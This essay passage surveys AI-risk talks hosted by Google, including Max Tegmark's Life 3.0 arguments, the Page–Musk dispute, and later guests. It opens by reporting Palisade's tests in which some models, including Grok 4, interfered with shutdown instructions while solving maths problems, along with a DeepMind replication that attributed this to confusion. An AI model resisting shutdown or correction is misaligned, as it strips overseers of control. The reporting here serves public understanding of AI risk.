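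Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test and found that the interference stopped once they told the models that the shutdown took priority over the maths. They concluded that the models had probably been confused about which instruction mattered more, rather than trying to preserve themselves. Palisade later reported that some other models, including xAI's Grok 4, continued to interfere despite clear instructions.

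Soares expected a system pursuing a task to treat a shutdown as an obstacle to finishing it, though he never claimed it would fear being switched off. Some of these models behaved as he expected while working on a few maths problems.

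## Max Tegmark in 2017, Stuart Russell, and AI speakers up to 2026

Talks at Google published Max Tegmark's one-hour talk on 5 December 2017, later in the same year as Soares's talk. Tegmark, an MIT physicist, had moved from studying the cosmos to studying intelligence. His new book, *Life 3.0*, asked what would happen once machines outperformed people at everything. Kurzweil, who had by then worked at Google for five years, had praised it. Tegmark had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds AI safety research.

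On the day the video appeared, DeepMind released a paper on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Starting with only the rules, it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, within four hours of training. This gave Google's staff a fresh example of a machine passing human ability very quickly, though in a narrow task.

### Three stages of life

Tegmark defines life as a process that can retain its complexity and replicate, and intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, according to a reader's notes on *Life 3.0* at sive.rs. Neither definition requires cells or a brain, so a machine could meet both. He then sorts life by how much of its own hardware and software it can design. An organism's hardware is its body, and its software is whatever it uses to process information, such as instincts, skills and knowledge.

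Bacteria are Life 1.0 because evolution supplies both their hardware and their software. A bacterium that swims towards sugar can't learn a better rule during its lifetime. Humans are Life 2.0 because they inherit their bodies but can add to their software by learning a language or a trade. Tegmark estimates in the book that a person's synapses store about 100 terabytes of information and their DNA only about one gigabyte, so most of what an adult knows must have come from learning.

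Life 3.0 would design its hardware as well as its software. The announcement for another of Tegmark's events, the Commonwealth Club's *Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), identifies this last stage with technology.

Tegmark admits that the boundaries are blurred. He suggests that mice might count as Life 1.1, since they learn a good deal but cannot pass most of it on. He said in his TED talk *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI* that pacemakers and cochlear implants had already made people "Life 2.1". Today's AI probably falls short of the third stage, because it helps write the code for its successors but people still build the chips and data centres.

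The last stage matters because a machine that could redesign its own hardware would not have the fixed limits of a human brain. A person can study for decades but can't acquire a brain a thousand times larger. Such redesign is one route to the intelligence explosion that Bostrom had described at Google three years before.

### The case for steering AI early

Davey (2017), in *Transcript*, published an interview with Tegmark about the book from that August. Tegmark said that intelligence is information processing by moving particles, and that no law of physics prevents people from building machines that do it better than they do. This establishes only that such machines are possible. He said leading researchers completely disagreed about when they might arrive, with some expecting them in decades and others in hundreds of years or never. The second group's position has since become much harder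 to defend.

Tegmark argued for starting early because he thinks people can't rely on learning from mistakes with technologies as powerful as nuclear weapons or superhuman AI, where the first serious mistake might be the last. People did learn this way with earlier technologies. They invented fire, had accidents and then invented the fire extinguisher, and they did the same with cars and seat belts. He describes the problem as a race between the power of a technology and the wisdom with which people manage it.

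That argument works for mistakes nobody can undo, but less well for ordinary faults in AI products, which companies repair after release. Tegmark therefore has to show that superintelligence is more like nuclear weapons than cars. The main support for this is Bostrom's point that a machine able to outwit people could stop them from correcting it.

He also argued that the answers people will need in 30 years may take 30 years of safety research to find, so they should not wait until "the night before some guys on Red Bull switch something on".

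### What Tegmark asked of AI developers

Much of the work Tegmark wanted AI researchers to do could begin at once. It involved making computers robust, transparent and hard to hack. He joked that nobody could hope to control a superintelligence while laptops still crashed. The work would save lives in the short term and train the researchers needed for the harder problems later. The plan is sensible, but it leaves out the problem Soares had described at Google, that a program can do harm by working exactly as written.

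Tegmark addressed that fault separately by dividing the problem of goals into three parts. A machine must learn what people want, adopt those aims as its own, and keep them as it becomes more intelligent. Children often learn what people want without adopting those aims, and they lose interest in Lego as they grow up. Tegmark did not want machines to lose interest in people in the same way.

The third part could fail even though a system with a goal has a reason to resist any change to it. In an example from Tegmark's book, people program an AI to get as many human souls as possible into heaven, and the AI later concludes that souls do not exist. It still has its goal, but the goal no longer determines what it should do. Human aims such as freedom or happiness could turn out to be similarly ill-defined.

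Someone also has to choose the AI's goals. Tegmark asked whether they should be those of Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton or ISIS, and said that the decision "can't just be left to tech nerds like myself", which would also apply to an audience of Google engineers.

Tegmark wanted the wider public to discuss what a good future would look like, so his book sketches 12 possible outcomes. In one of his examples, machines produce all goods and services. If governments share the proceeds, everyone gets a permanent holiday, but if the owners keep everything, other people could starve. Even people with enough money might lack a purpose. Tegmark was hopeful about that because children are happy without jobs. The comparison is less reassuring than he intended, because children depend on adults who care about them, and his original question was whether machines would care about people.

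In January 2017 Tegmark's institute organised a conference at Asilomar, California, that produced 23 principles for AI, which he reprinted in the book. Under these principles, developers should cooperate so that competition does not lead them to cut corners on safety, and should avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind signed them.

None of this required Google to stop building more capable AI. In March 2023, however, Tegmark's institute published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

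### Larry Page and digital life

Tegmark uses the term "digital utopians" for people who expect advanced AI to turn out well almost automatically and see it as the next step in evolution. In the first chapter of *Life 3.0*, he calls Larry Page the most influential of them and recounts an argument he heard between Page and Elon Musk at a party in 2015. This was apparently the argument in which Page called Musk a "specieist".

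In Tegmark's account, Page said digital life was a natural and desirable stage in the development of the cosmos. Page believed that if people let digital minds go free instead of trying to stop or enslave them, the outcome would almost certainly be good. He also thought life would have to become digital to spread through the galaxy. He feared that alarm about AI would delay this future or lead the military to take control of the technology. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything people care about.

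Tegmark agrees with Page more than the story suggests. He told the interviewer that human brains contain no "secret sauce" beyond elementary particles, and he hopes that life will spread through the cosmos for billions of years. But unlike Page, he doesn't think people can count on a good result. He said he was optimistic, but not in the way he is confident that the sun will rise tomorrow, because a good future would take planning and hard work.

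Tegmark seems to have the stronger argument. Calling something the next step in evolution doesn't make it good, since evolution has also produced parasites and plagues. Page's view works better as a warning against prejudice. If digital minds can suffer or enjoy their lives, the fact that they run on silicon is a poor reason to ignore them. Musk could accept that and still want to know what those minds would do to people.

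Tegmark, who gives this account, was closer to Musk than to Page. Musk had given Tegmark's institute $10 million for safety research in 2015 and had publicly recommended the book, while Page does not appear to have published his own version. It is unclear whether Tegmark repeated the story in his Google talk, but employees could read it near the beginning of the book while Page was still chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

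### AI guests after Tegmark

There seems to be no recording or announcement of a Talks at Google appearance by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote *Human Compatible*.

The table lists a talk from 2021 and the four episodes about AI that the series' podcast released between late November 2024 and mid-April 2026. The list of guests since Tegmark is partial because the YouTube channel has thousands more videos than the podcast has episodes. The 2025 dates are podcast release dates, and the visits may have been earlier.

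| Subject | Guests | Date | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | César Hidalgo | February 2021 | How people judge machines |
| Practical use | Ravi Bapna and Anindya Ghose | 21 January 2025 | AI in health, education and home life |
| Practical use | Daniela Rus and Gregory Mone | 25 March 2025 | Robots |
| Practical use | Moritz Baier-Lentz | 10 June 2025 | AI in video games |
| Work | Venkat Ramaswamy and Krishnan Narayanan | 5 August 2025 | People and AI working together |

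Hidalgo spoke about people's bias in judging machines, a less common topic than machines' bias against people. According to Talks at Google's *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), he and his colleagues ran dozens of randomised experiments to compare reactions to the same action by a person and by a machine. They found that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results. For example, a politician who takes a risk to save a whole town and fails gets more credit for trying than an algorithm that does the same. This is relevant to how the public will react to AI accidents, but the experiments did not measure how often AI systems treat people unfairly.

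The guests in 2025 were mostly optimistic. Bapna and Ghose, business professors, wanted to "counter the backlash" against AI by showing its benefits in everyday life, though their framework also includes fair and ethical use. Rus, who directs MIT's main AI laboratory, and Mone, a science writer, made a hopeful case for robots. According to Talks at Google (2025), they also considered the moral consequences. Another guest, Baier-Lentz, invests in games companies.

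Ramaswamy and Narayanan came closest to addressing one of Tegmark's questions, how people would live if machines did all the jobs. They expected human ingenuity and AI to create value together, and described this as an industrial revolution, but "not one defined by automation". Their book is a practical guide for business leaders, so it offers little help to anyone who expects machines to eventually work without people.

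Those four episodes were among 74 in the period. Judging by the descriptions in the Talks at Google podcast feed, none was mainly about catastrophic risk, and no guest came to criticise Google. Several guests had worked there, including Jenny Wood, who spent 18 years at the company before returning to promote a career guide.

Google's other series, Google TechTalks, included a more sceptical talk, *AI Snake Oil*. It has the same title as a book by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that many AI products do not work as advertised, especially those meant to predict how individuals will behave.

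In September 2025, Soares was promoting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his new book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He discussed it on a podcast from Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025). He argued that current AI systems are hard to predict or control because engineers grow them instead of crafting them, and that humanity would get no second attempt with superintelligence. He had presented a set of unsolved technical problems to Google's staff in 2017, but by 2025 he wanted an international ban on research towards superintelligence.

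Neither author appeared on the Talks at Google podcast in the seven months after publication. That is very weak evidence of a refusal, because the podcast released only four episodes in that period, down from about two a week. Those episodes featured a tennis coach, a neurologist, the cast of a Broadway musical and the presenters of a comedy series about maps.

### Google's Dialogues interviews

In Dialogues on Technology and Society, Google executives usually interview the guests. Google's *6 new conversations with global leaders on AI and society* describes the series as a way to engage with people who "hold different perspectives on AI", with the aim of developing the technology for everyone's benefit. James Manyika, the executive responsible for research, technology and society, discussed regulation with Ngaire Woods, who heads Oxford's school of government. Kent Walker, the president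 of global affairs, talked to the MIT researcher Andrew McAfee about economic growth. Google promoted these six conversations on its public policy website in *Introducing a new podcast series about technology and society*.

Guests in Google's *Dialogues on Technology and Society* include David Petraeus, a retired general, who spoke with Walker about digital defence, and Paolo Benanti, a Catholic priest, who spoke with Manyika about what AI can teach us about humanity.

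The people who run Talks at Google have less control over a speaker's argument than those who run Dialogues. A volunteer host may ask questions, but an author such as Tegmark can spend most of an hour making a case in his own words. In Dialogues, the questioner often has a senior job at Google and a professional interest in how the company's AI appears. According to Talks at Google, speakers license their material to the company, and Google does not endorse any product or technology they present.

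Some Dialogues events also promote Google's own projects. According to Google's *Highlights from the Dialogues stage at I/O 2025* (2025), Hassabis and the film director Darren Aronofsky discussed storytelling at the company's annual developer conference, with a Google vice-president as moderator. They described a partnership between DeepMind and Aronofsky's company, Primordial Soup, and previewed a film from the partnership.

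Dialogues guests discuss the need for regulation and risks such as threats to democracy. But an executive who asks about a danger can steer the conversation towards what Google is doing about it, or towards a more comfortable subject. The interview with the journalist Thomas Friedman ended with a question about what kept him optimistic, according to Google's *A conversation with Thomas Friedman about AI*.

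The biographer Walter Isaacson was a guest on 19 November 2026. Google's *Walter Isaacson on creativity in the AI age* (2026) describes the episode as a discussion of how great innovators of the past can inspire creativity and human judgement.
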